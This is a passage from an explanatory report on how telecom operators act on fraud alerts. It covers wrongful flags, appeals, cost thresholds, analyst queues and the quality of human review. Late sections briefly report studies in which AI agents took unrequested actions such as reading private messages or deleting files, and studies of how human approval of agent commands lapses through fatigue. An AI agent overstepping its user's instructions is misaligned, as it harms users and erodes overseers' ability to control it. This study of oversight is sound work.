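*Real Customer Flagged as Fraudster* (Priezkalns) describes an older case involving Dave Parr, a customer of the British operator Three. Parr ordered a handset upgrade by phone, passed the security checks and asked for delivery to an address other than his home. Three rang him twice that afternoon to confirm, but he had poor signal. The company cancelled the order and reported an impersonation to Cifas, which runs a fraud database that British companies share. When Parr asked about the missing handset, Three sent him another and did not mention the report. Just under a month after the report, the bank Nationwide froze one of his accounts, which held £2,600.

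The marker was plainly a problem for Parr, although Three said it was there to protect Parr and the debt advice site Debt Camel tells readers that a "Victim of Impersonation" marker is not a problem. The bank decides how to respond to a marker, whatever the operator meant by it.

British companies make many such reports. Mobile UK's *How UK mobile operators are using AI and data insights* reports a record of over 444,000 cases in the national fraud database in 2025. Accusing someone of fraud in that database requires strong evidence. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4386735*, a ruling on a Nationwide customer, says the bank first needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed a fraud or financial crime. *DRN 5215997*, another Ombudsman ruling on a Nationwide case, found some of the account's activity suspicious but concluded that the marker should be removed, because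 Cifas sets a high standard of proof. A single alert from a detector with 8% precision, as in the earlier example, would fall far short of that standard.

Operators also give banks information while a customer is making a payment. According to Telco Magazine's *MNOs Unite With Banks to Tackle a Million-Dollar Fraud Wave*, Scam Signal, a service built by British operators and banks, uses data on call patterns and SIM changes to spot payments that a scammer may have talked someone into making.

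*Scam Signal API* (2025), a case study by the operators' trade body GSMA, says the service covers 85% of British mobile users and improves detection by up to 40%, with a "false positive rate of 3:1". If that means three false alarms for each real fraud, as it usually does in banking, the precision is 25%. That is good enough for a bank to pause a payment and check with the customer, but a bank that froze accounts on the same evidence would freeze three unnecessarily for each scam it caught.

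In a trial by the operator VodafoneThree, banks pass information to the operator by helping to write rules that separate their genuine texts from imitations. The operator's software then blocks the imitations. The trial began with Barclays and now includes TSB and The Co-operative Bank. It has stopped more than 2 million messages since August 2025, according to a press release reproduced in *VodafoneThree blocks over 2 million fraud attempts for banking sector* (Baldock, 2026). The release does not describe VodafoneThree passing flags about its customers to the banks. Still, rules the banks help to write take effect in the operator's system, and if one is wrong, a customer may never receive a real message from their bank.

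India has gone furthest in sharing flags. Its telecom department uses the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator to rate suspicious phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk, and shares the ratings with banks and payment firms. The ratings draw on cybercrime complaints, reports from the public and information from banks, according to SSF Global's *Financial Fraud Risk Indicator flags high risk mobile numbers*. A bank can respond by warning the payer, delaying the payment or declining it.

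By August 2025, 34 banks and payment firms had frozen about a million accounts and wallets, as Governance Now's *How DoT’s Fraud Risk Indicator empowers stakeholders* (2025) reports. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that the Fraud Risk Indicator stopped suspicious payments worth 50.4 billion rupees in its first 15 months. That total would include any legitimate payments stopped by mistake.

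Because the rating is attached to a number, someone who receives a reassigned number could inherit the last holder's rating. They may first learn of it when a payment fails. Their bank can then release the payment, but it cannot correct the rating that other banks see.

### What a working appeal needs

An appeal starts with a notice that gives a reason. The reason can be useful without revealing a detection threshold, though operators worry, with some justification, that explanations help fraudsters find their thresholds. The furniture importer's operator could have emailed: "We have barred international calls because of unusual calls to Vietnam this evening. Your other calls still work." The manager would have known at once what to explain, and an intruder would have learned little more than they already knew from the failed calls.

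A notice from the British provider Plusnet, which a forum user posted in *Outgoing calls suspended* (2023), only partly explains how a suspension is undone. Plusnet told the customer that it had stopped their outgoing calls after a complaint about nuisance calls, and promised an email and restored service if an investigation cleared them. But it gave no date for a decision, and it added a £5.76 fee to the next bill before anyone had established whether the complaint was true.

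The customer also needs a way to reply that does not depend on the blocked phone. Someone whose incoming service is suspended can't receive a text or an identity code sent to that number, and can't use a web form that requires logging in to a locked account. Operators can also email notices, allow calls to customer service from a suspended line, and let people prove their identity in a shop.

Fraudsters will try the same route, so the strength of the check should depend on what the operator is restoring. Lifting a bar on calls from the SIM card a customer has used for years gives an impostor little unless they also have the card, but if the operator lifts a hold on SIM changes, the impostor could take over the number and receive the victim's bank codes.

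Whoever answers the customer must be able to reverse the action, and the software must not override that decision. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a bank that blocked a customer's card and online access in July 2025 over a $1,000 payment. The bank texted her about the payment, she spoke to an employee the next morning, and the bank restored her access. When it blocked her again in August, she confirmed the payment by phone and was told that her access would be restored. Later that day the bank blocked her a third time and emailed her that it had begun an investigation.

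Finally, an appeal needs a deadline. Ofcom (2021) requires British providers to resolve complaints "in a timely manner" or tell customers of their right to outside dispute resolution. For someone without a working phone, a timely decision means one within hours. An operator can enforce this by making each hold expire unless an employee reviews the case and extends it. The risk of a slow review then falls on the operator, which can hire more reviewers, instead of on a customer who can only wait. Some fraudsters will get their service back when the queue is long, so the right length for a hold depends on the sums in the next section.

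When an appeal succeeds, the operator should lift the block, refund any fee, mark the alert as false so that it does not count against the customer later, and withdraw whatever it told other companies. If Three had withdrawn its report when it sent Parr the second handset, Nationwide might have had no marker to act on.

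## Calculating when to act at once and when to wait for a person

To decide whether to act on an alert at once or wait for an analyst, an operator can compare the average cost of each choice. This requires estimating four quantities.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the account is fraudulent, L the loss per minute while the fraud continues, W the review delay in minutes, and C the cost of a wrongful action. Assume for now that the action stops the fraud completely and the analyst always decides correctly.

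Acting at once does harm only if the customer is honest, which has probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting does harm only if the account is fraudulent, so its average cost is pLW. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pLW, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + LW)

Suppose calls through a hacked office phone system lose $20 a minute, a review takes 60 minutes, and wrongly suspending a firm's whole service costs $2,000. An hour of fraud costs $1,200, so the threshold for acting at once is a 62.5% chance that the fraud is real (2,000 / 3,200). If only 15% of the detector's alerts are correct, as in the earlier example with ten million lines, the operator should wait for the analyst.

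The threshold depends heavily on the type of fraud. A fraudulent subscription that loses $0.05 a minute loses only $3 during the review, so the threshold rises to 99.85%. At the rate of the Maryland doctor's bill, nearly $700 a minute, the threshold falls to about 4.6%. A milder action also lowers the threshold. If wrongly barring international calls costs the firm $100 and the fraud would lose $20 a minute, the operator should bar the calls at once when the chance of fraud exceeds 7.7%.

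The same formula gives the longest acceptable delay as (1 − p)C / (pL). With a 15% chance of fraud and losses of $20 a minute, waiting is cheaper than a full suspension for up to about nine and a half hours. An operator with an analyst on duty will finish the review well within that time, but one that leaves Friday evening's alerts until Monday will exceed it.

L should measure the money someone loses, which can differ from the retail price of the calls. Fawcett and Provost explain that most mobile calls at the time went to landlines, so a defrauded carrier had to pay to use the landline network. It also paid other carriers, at retail prices, for calls made outside its home territory. Calls within an operator's own network may cost it much less, though they can congest a cell site and stop paying customers from getting through.

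### The hold as a third option

An operator can also place a hold on the account until an analyst has reviewed the case. The harm from a wrongful hold grows with its length, so let h be its cost per minute. The average cost of holding is (1 − p)hW and the average cost of waiting is still pLW. W appears in both and cancels out, so a hold is cheaper than waiting when:

p > h / (h + L)

With h at $1 and L at $20, the threshold is about 4.8%, regardless of how long the review takes. An alert precision of 8% is therefore high enough to justify a hold, but far too low to justify a suspension. For the subscription fraud at $0.05 a minute, the threshold is 95%, so the operator should usually wait for a person to review the case before acting on the line.

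The length of the delay cancels out only if the harm grows steadily. Suppose a hold also costs $30 as soon as it starts, because a call fails and the customer has to ring customer service. The threshold for placing a hold is then 7% if the review takes 60 minutes and 26% if it takes five. Operators with fast analysts therefore have less reason to use holds.

A hold may also stop only part of the fraud. If an intruder barred from international calls switches to expensive domestic numbers, the hold might prevent only 80% of the loss. It would then be cheaper than waiting when the probability of fraud is above 5.9%. A full suspension saves $240 more than the hold if the account is fraudulent but costs $1,940 more if the customer is honest, so it is worthwhile only above 89%. Between 5.9% and 89%, the hold is the cheapest option. The section on data protection covers whether the law treats a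 hold as a decision about the customer.

### Paying for reviews and allowing for mistakes

Real reviews cost money and analysts make mistakes. Let R be the cost of a review, m the share of frauds the analyst misses, e the share of honest customers the analyst wrongly acts against, and T the further loss from each missed fraud. If nobody reviews an automatic suspension afterwards, acting at once is cheaper when:

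p > ((1 − e)C − R) / ((1 − e)C + LW + mT)

Suppose a review costs $10, a missed fraud goes on to cost $5,000, and the analyst misses 15% of frauds and wrongly acts against 3% of honest customers. The threshold for suspending the hacked firm then falls from 62.5% to about 50%. If the analyst misses 45% of frauds, it falls to 36%, because waiting for a decision is worth less when the decision is more likely to be wrong.

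However, this argument for automatic suspension fails if an analyst reviews the case afterwards. The operator then pays for the review and suffers from missed frauds either way, so the threshold returns to about 62%. A hold always ends in a review, so its threshold stays at 4.8%, and an operator can use the same rule for holds whether its analysts are mediocre or excellent.

The cost of a review matters most for weak alerts. In this example, if ignoring a fraud costs $5,000 and reviewing it limits the loss to $1,200, a $10 review by a reliable analyst saves the operator money on average only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.26%.

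### More alerts mean longer delays

The examples so far treat the review delay as fixed, but it depends on how many alerts the software raises. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order, with some reviews taking longer than others. If alerts arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) an hour and the analyst can clear μ (mu) an hour, the average time from alert to decision, in hours, is:

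W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If an analyst can clear ten cases an hour, the average time from alert to decision is 30 minutes when eight alerts arrive each hour and two hours when 9.5 arrive. A 19% increase in alerts makes the delay four times as long. Each review takes about six minutes in both cases, and the rest is waiting. If ten or more alerts arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing.

With losses of $20 a minute, the threshold for a full suspension is 77% when the delay is 30 minutes but 45% when it is two hours. By this calculation, a detector that raises more false alarms, and so lengthens the delay, makes it easier to justify suspending people without a review, which is an uncomfortable result.

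The calculation assumes a fixed number of analysts, but the operator can change that number. At 9.5 alerts an hour, a second analyst would cut the average delay from two hours to about eight minutes. If 8% of the alerts are frauds that each cost $20 a minute, this would save about $1,700 an hour, probably far more than the analyst's wage.

Even so, few operators could review everything a weak detector flags. In the earlier example of a million lines, one analyst would need 1,089 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to review the 10,890 alerts.

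Each alert sent for review also delays the others. At eight alerts an hour, one more adds about 2.5 hours of waiting across all cases. At 9.5 an hour, it adds about 40 hours, nearly all of it to other cases. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for this delay when deciding which social media posts people should review. Their software makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post, then sends it to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the estimated harm from the added delay.

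Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove a similar result for language models that can pass questions to human experts. When waiting, expert review and wrong answers all carry penalties, the best policy sends a question to an expert if the model's expected accuracy is below a threshold that depends on the backlog. Neither paper studies fraud, but both suggest that an operator should adjust its threshold for review according to how busy its analysts are.

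The order of the queue matters too. The patent *Self-learning real-time prioritization of telecommunication fraud control actions* describes software that puts the cases most likely to be fraud first. If nobody decides a case within a set time, the system files it, with "unworked" as one possible outcome.

Ranking cases by probability of fraud alone ignores how quickly money is being lost. A case with a 90% chance of fraud at $0.05 a minute loses 4.5 cents a minute on average, while one with a 10% chance at $20 a minute loses $2. If both reviews take equally long, the analyst should open the second case first. The operator should also keep updating the probability while a case waits. *Automated fraud management in transaction-based networks*, a patent by Baulier, Cahill and colleagues from the equipment maker Lucent, describes a system that re-evaluates open cases as new calls arrive, so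 a case that did not justify a hold at 19:05 might justify one at 19:15.

### A simulation with too few analysts

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates these trade-offs for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix transfers settle in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. In the simulation, the transfer goes through if no analyst has decided by then.

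The simulator has 1.08 million accounts, which make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. The team matched the simulator's fraud rate and several other features to central bank data, but had no public data on how analysts work, so they assumed that a typical review takes six minutes and that analysts refuse 3% of the honest transfers they see. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review, but only 55% of scams in which the victim was persuaded to pay.

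They compared four policies with a team of six analysts, then halved the team without changing the policies.

| Policy | Victims' money lost with six analysts | Victims' money lost with three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Let every transfer through | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Send high-scoring transfers to analysts, up to an hourly limit | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| Send high-scoring transfers to analysts and block the highest-scoring ones automatically | 12.1% | 32.0% |
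| Send fewer transfers to analysts as the queue grows, with no automatic blocks | 22.1% | 31.4% |

With six analysts, automatic blocking worked best, partly because it stopped the most suspicious transfers without using review time. With three, it did no better than the policy that adjusted to the queue. Under the blocking policy, 77% of alerts expired before anyone made a decision, compared with 12% under the queue-aware policy. In early runs, the queue-aware policy appeared to work best with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

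Scheduling mattered as much as the choice of policy. When the team worked the same total hours but matched its shifts to the flow of transfers, the share of alerts that expired under the blocking policy fell from 52% to 2%. A telecom operator could schedule more analysts for weekends, when fraudsters often strike.

Analysts also caused most of the wrongful refusals. Over 20 days with the full team, the blocking policy led to about 404 refusals of honest transfers, 361 by analysts and 43 by the software. This follows largely from the assumed 3% error rate, but even a low rate produces many mistakes over thousands of reviews.

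The result reversed when the team added so much noise to the scores that many honest transfers received the maximum score. The blocking policy then stopped about 423,000 honest transfers, and the combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was nearly eight times the victims' money at stake. Doing nothing was the cheapest policy. With a moderately weak detector, automatic blocking still cut victims' losses, but only by about 27%.

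The staffing results depend on the assumed review times and accuracy. The simulated losses also probably underestimate what any one bank would lose, because the simulation applies each policy at every bank at once and can catch stolen money as it moves between accounts.

Telecom operators should be especially careful about copying the blocking policy. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that wrongly blocking a transfer costs R$50 plus 2% of the amount. For a transfer of R$1,975, the average in accepted fraud claims, that is R$89.50. If none of the money is recovered later, blocking the transfer is cheaper than letting it through once the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%. The closest telecom equivalent to blocking a transfer is refusing a single call or top-up. Wrongly suspending a phone line can do far more damage.

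### Learning which cases to send to people

In "learning to defer", software learns from past cases which decisions to make itself and which to leave to people. In the simplest approach, the software sends people the cases where its prediction is uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to work published in 1970. People may find the uncertain cases just as hard, so later methods also estimate whether a person would do better.

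Alves and colleagues developed a version for teams with limited time. One model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then assigns each batch of alerts to get as many correct decisions as possible within each analyst's workload limit. The training gives more weight to the costlier kind of mistake and needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which an operator would normally have on file.

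They tested it on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, a false alarm counted as 5.7% of a missed fraud, so rejecting an application was worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeded about 5.4%. On average, the method reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 8.4%. With the smaller of two alert volumes, its mistakes were equivalent to 3.4 missed frauds per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 when alerts were shared out randomly and 4.6 when the model decided them all. When false alarms counted for very little, it did no better than random sharing at that volume.

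The experiment offers modest evidence about when to leave people out. It sent only about a tenth of the alerts to the model and the rest to simulated analysts, so it mainly tested how to match alerts to analysts. Real decisions are hard to obtain for such research. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing these methods on fraud alerts, uses 50 simulated analysts because no large dataset of human decisions was available.

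When software decides which cases people review, its mistakes can also go unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues point out that if a model overestimates its accuracy on some type of question, it stops sending those questions to experts and never receives the answers that would correct it. Their method starts by assuming the model's accuracy is as low as it could be, and relies on the model only after enough expert reviews. In their tests on mathematics and medical questions, when experts were busy, it also worked much better than a method that ignored the queue.

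Alves and colleagues warn that if the software sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and their performance will look worse. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging their performance on those.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule works only with a true probability, which many detectors do not produce. In the earlier example of a badly calibrated detector, a line with a score of 0.8 had only a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent. An operator that treated the score as a probability would suspend the line, because 80% is above the 62.5% threshold. Suspending it would cost $1,992 on average, compared with $4.80 for waiting, and even a hold would be a mistake.

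Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that a score alone should never authorise an automatic action. Analysts check a random sample of past cases, and the software may act alone on a range of scores only if recent checks show a low enough error rate. In the simplest version of this test, an operator would need to check 59 random blocks and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its automatic blocks were wrongful. Deng's own test is stricter because it covers many thresholds and dates, and it can adjust for old evidence.

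Deng simulated such checks on public datasets of online purchases, card payments and Bitcoin transactions. The checks supported automatic approval for much of the traffic in all three datasets, but supported automatic blocking only for Bitcoin. When fraud is rare, automatic approval is much easier to justify than automatic blocking.

The checks also take analysts' time. For online purchases, checking 10% of transactions kept total human review lowest, at about 23% of all transactions. Checking 5% raised the total to 27% because it gave the software too little evidence to act on, while checking 30% raised it to 38%.

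A second weakness is that a wrongful suspension harms some customers far more than others, so using one average cost for everyone would treat some of them very badly. If an hour of fraud costs $1,200, the threshold for suspension is a 14% probability of fraud when a wrongful suspension costs $200, and 94% when it costs $20,000.

An operator that cannot agree on the cost of a wrongful suspension can infer one from its current policy. If it suspends lines once the chance of fraud reaches 20%, and an hour's delay in stopping fraud would cost $1,200, it is implicitly valuing a wrongful suspension at $300. Managers may find it easier to judge whether $300 is too low than to choose a figure from scratch. Some harms, such as losing access to emergency calls, are better handled by ruling out the action that causes them.

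The rule also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the operator places a one-hour hold after each of 1,000 alerts, and 8% of the alerts are correct, then at the prices used above the holds prevent $96,000 of fraud and cost honest customers $55,200. The holds save more than they cost, but the customers who bear that cost may not benefit at all.

If a wrongful hold costs the operator itself only 5 cents a minute, mostly in calls to customer service, its threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.25%. At that level it would hold about 400 honest customers for every fraudster. In a SIM swap, by contrast, the operator itself loses almost nothing, so it has little reason to act quickly if it counts only its own losses.

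The operator's calculation would come closer to the full cost if it had to refund customers for fraud it was too slow to stop and credit those whose service it wrongly restricted. At a credit of $1 a minute, the furniture importer's 38 minutes without international calls would have cost the operator $38.

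## What the human reviewer does, and when approval becomes a formality

The last section's calculations assumed an analyst who misses 15% of frauds and wrongly acts against 3% of honest customers. Whether a real analyst matches those rates depends on how they review the case before approving the action. An analyst who approves every proposed bar without reading the case delays the bars but doesn't prevent any wrongful ones.

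### A review at AT&T

Becker and colleagues report that each AT&T analyst picked cases from a speciality, such as business or residential lines, and began by retrieving the phone number's call records. A table was enough for a few calls. For a long history, the analyst could open a chart with time along the bottom and a vertical line for each call. The line's height showed how long the call lasted and its colour showed the country. Shading marked office hours, and small ticks marked calls that overlapped or went to numbers with a history of fraud.

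The chart included all recent calls, so the analyst could compare the suspicious ones with the customer's normal pattern. In one example with 7,000 calls, two weeks of out-of-hours calls to a single country stood out at once, partly because so many were the same length.

The analyst could study the calls with or without looking at the alerts. If the calls suggested a hacked PBX or voicemail system, the analyst rang the customer and offered a temporary block. The analyst logged every voicemail, callback and block in the case file, where colleagues could find them if the number came up again.

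Analysts also judged how much work a case deserved, given the money at stake, the effort needed and the chance of a false alarm. AT&T's statisticians chose to let analysts sort and filter the cases themselves rather than combine these factors into one importance score.

The analyst in the furniture importer's case did much of this, but barred the firm's calls after one unanswered call to its office. Oracle's manual leaves the number of call attempts to each company's rules. If the analyst had also tried the manager's mobile, the manager could have explained the stranded container before the bar took effect.

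### AT&T's case for human judgement

Becker and colleagues argued that a detector need not be perfect if a person checks its alerts and treats them as clues. They had seen several attempts to build software that learned to copy analysts' actions, and thought the analysts' intuition was extremely difficult to codify. They wrote that "usually only a human can strike the balance" between letting fraud continue and cutting off a service that a business needs.

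Part of that claim is out of date. Once an operator has put a price on a wrongful action, software can use the formula in the last section to calculate the balance instantly. The formula still needs a good estimate of the probability of fraud, but software has become better at producing one. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that language models beat people at detecting fraud in an investment setting. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with several steps, investigate cases, and a policy determines which ones go to a person. Neither paper is about phone accounts, where an analyst may know things about local businesses that the software does not.

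The analyst's ability to find information missing from the records has held up better. Nothing in the importer's calls suggested a stranded container, and the operator learned of it only by talking to the manager. Software can now hold a phone conversation, so an operator could automate this step as well, but someone would still have to check that the answer made sense.

Experienced reviewers may also have their own ways of checking an AI tool's output. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts often compared an AI tool's suggestions with their traditional behavioural analysis. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes software that drafts money-laundering case reports for investigators to edit. Its designers rejected an "approve-and-go" process to keep investigators involved. A fluent draft could still sway an investigator who has no time to check the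 evidence behind it.

### What fraud analysts do with a score

The most relevant experiment comes from online retail. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, asked three professional fraud analysts to review past purchases at a large retailer. The retailer's software had automatically approved the safest 82% of purchases and declined the riskiest 3%. The analysts reviewed purchases in between, of which 15% were fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, and they reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

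| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
| Details and fraud score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Details, score and explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 58–67 seconds | 2.6–3.2% |
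| Details, score and random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62 seconds | 1.6% |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and declined fewer legitimate purchases, but they caught no more fraud. The money lost to wrong decisions did not change significantly. Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each of which the researchers counted as ten extra minutes.

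The explanations, which listed the six details that had most affected the score, slowed the analysts down and made them more confident but did not improve their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw the score alone, and of between 27% and 36% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made of irrelevant details, such as the seconds on a purchase's timestamp, gave broadly similar results. The analysts could tell these explanations were poor but did not escalate more cases as a result.

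Accuracy understates how well the analysts did, because approving every purchase would have been correct 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price and a wrongly declined purchase as costing 0.8 times. With those weights, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, including future business, if all purchases were the same size. The analysts lost 9.5% when they worked without the score.

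An earlier experiment with the same retailer and analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when analysts saw the score, although they made decisions about 25% faster. Half the purchases in that test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts were used to, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this may have hurt the analysts' performance. An operator should therefore test reviewers on a realistic mix of cases. Both experiments had only three analysts, who always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the differences.

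### Deference and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A telecom operator creates the same problem if an analyst can approve blocking an account with one click but must write a paragraph to reject the block.

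Professionals doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks. The four studies that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

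Reviewers can also develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as facing so many requests that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that users were careless.

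In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while the company's automatic check blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have caught 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

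Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Fraud review also differs from reviewing commands, because a command often contains enough information to judge whether it is dangerous, whereas an analyst may need to phone the customer to find out whether a bar is justified. Still, a fraud analyst who approves dozens of similar bars in a row could easily lose concentration in the same way.

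Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to more careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually allowed 40.3% of these unrequested actions. Others set standing rules first, which cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11. But they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked about the unrequested actions, they approved 66.8%. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but others involved reading private messages or deleting a file.

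Better evidence helps reviewers reject bad actions, but it takes time to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an AI agent's actions. The volunteers approved 55% of the actions that broke the user's instructions when they saw a short description of each action, 32.5% when they saw a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when the display linked the relevant steps to the likely consequence. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the linked evidence. Approval of legitimate actions also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

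For an analyst, the equivalent of the short description is "Suspicious international calls: approve bar?" A more useful screen would show the importer's usual calls, the new calls to Vietnam, what the bar would stop and whether anyone had reached the customer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with AI agents. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not explain what the action would do; some incidents involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to finish work. A fraud manager should be equally careful about treating a year of approved account bars as permission to automate them.

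### Time quotas and one-sided blame

Managers can discourage proper reviews without meaning to. If they expect ten cases an hour, an analyst has six minutes for each, which may not be long enough to ring a customer and wait for a callback. Deciding without calling is much faster. Research on whether time pressure increases automation bias is inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. But even without that bias, an analyst who has no time to gather evidence has little basis for disagreeing with the fraud score.

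Blame can also distort decisions. Managers can trace the loss from a missed fraud to an analyst, while a wrongly barred customer may only complain to another department or leave for a competitor. Suppose an analyst expects 20 times as much trouble for a missed fraud as for a wrongful bar. To minimize the expected trouble, the analyst would approve a bar whenever the chance of fraud exceeded 1/21, or about 4.8%. At the 8% precision in the earlier example, the analyst would bar the average flagged customer.

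An operator can correct this by counting both wrongful bars and missed frauds against the same team's results, using the costs from the last section. It also has to give analysts enough time to do what it asks.

### When employees let the fraud through

Fraudsters can also exploit human approval. In 2019, a Princeton University team tested five American carriers for *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). The team opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier. Assistants then phoned customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new card. They simulated attackers who knew only the victim's name and phone number.

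PhoneArena reports that all ten attempts succeeded at each of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. Nine of the 20 attempts at Tracfone and US Mobile also succeeded, for a total of 39 out of 50. Callers who failed a security question said they had forgotten the answer and tried another question, and one correct answer was generally enough.

Some of the questions were easy to defeat. An attacker could buy a refill card, add credit to the victim's account and give that payment as proof of identity. Some carriers asked for recently dialled numbers, which an attacker could learn by tricking the victim into calling a number. In these cases the employee could follow the carrier's procedure and still give the victim's number to a thief.

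In the nine swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile, the carriers' software let employees move the number even though the caller had never given a correct answer. One AT&T employee told a caller whether guesses at a payment date were getting closer. A person had handled all 39 requests, so having a human in the process did not protect the customer.

Some employees help fraudsters deliberately. In September 2026, a judge sentenced a former AT&T store employee to 16 months in prison (McNamara, 2026, *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps*). The employee had sold access to AT&T's network to criminals who used SIM swaps to steal almost $600,000 from customers. Clearer evidence on the screen would not have prevented this, because the employee already knew the requests were fraudulent.

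Carriers have changed their procedures since the Princeton tests. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers. EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* says the company credits identity checks and its SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection features for the drop in attacks since 2022. The 99% figure is T-Mobile's own, but it suggests that carriers can prevent SIM-swap attacks much better than they did in 2019.

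### How to tell whether a review is real

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from Britain's data protection regulator, cites a survey of organisations that use AI. 84% said they checked the outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures don't show how often a check caught a mistake, so they reveal little about how well organisations review automated decisions. The section on data protection covers the legal test of meaningful review.

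A simple way to check whether approval has become a formality is to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software. The right rate depends on the quality of the alerts. Suppose the software proposes barring the account after every alert, 15% of the alerts are correct, and analysts approve 97% of the proposals. At most 15 of every 97 approvals are justified, so analysts approve at least 82 wrongful bars for every 100 proposed. If 98% of the alerts are correct, the same approval rate may be reasonable. Managers should not set a target for disagreement, because analysts could meet it by rejecting cases at random.

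To learn whether the disagreements are justified, an operator can add test cases with known answers to the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Some should be honest customers whose records look alarming, like the importer, and others should be real frauds with modest scores. The cases must not trigger real account actions, and should be rare enough that the queue still resembles normal work. A few tests are weak evidence about any one analyst, because someone who gets 20 out of 20 right could have an error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's test shows that this method can expose poor reviewing, but not that it makes people more careful.

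Another approach is to have the analyst record a decision before seeing the software's score. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design in an experiment on identifying aircraft, recording each person's answer before and after advice from an AI or a human analyst. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that suits this design and counts how often wrong advice changes a correct first answer.

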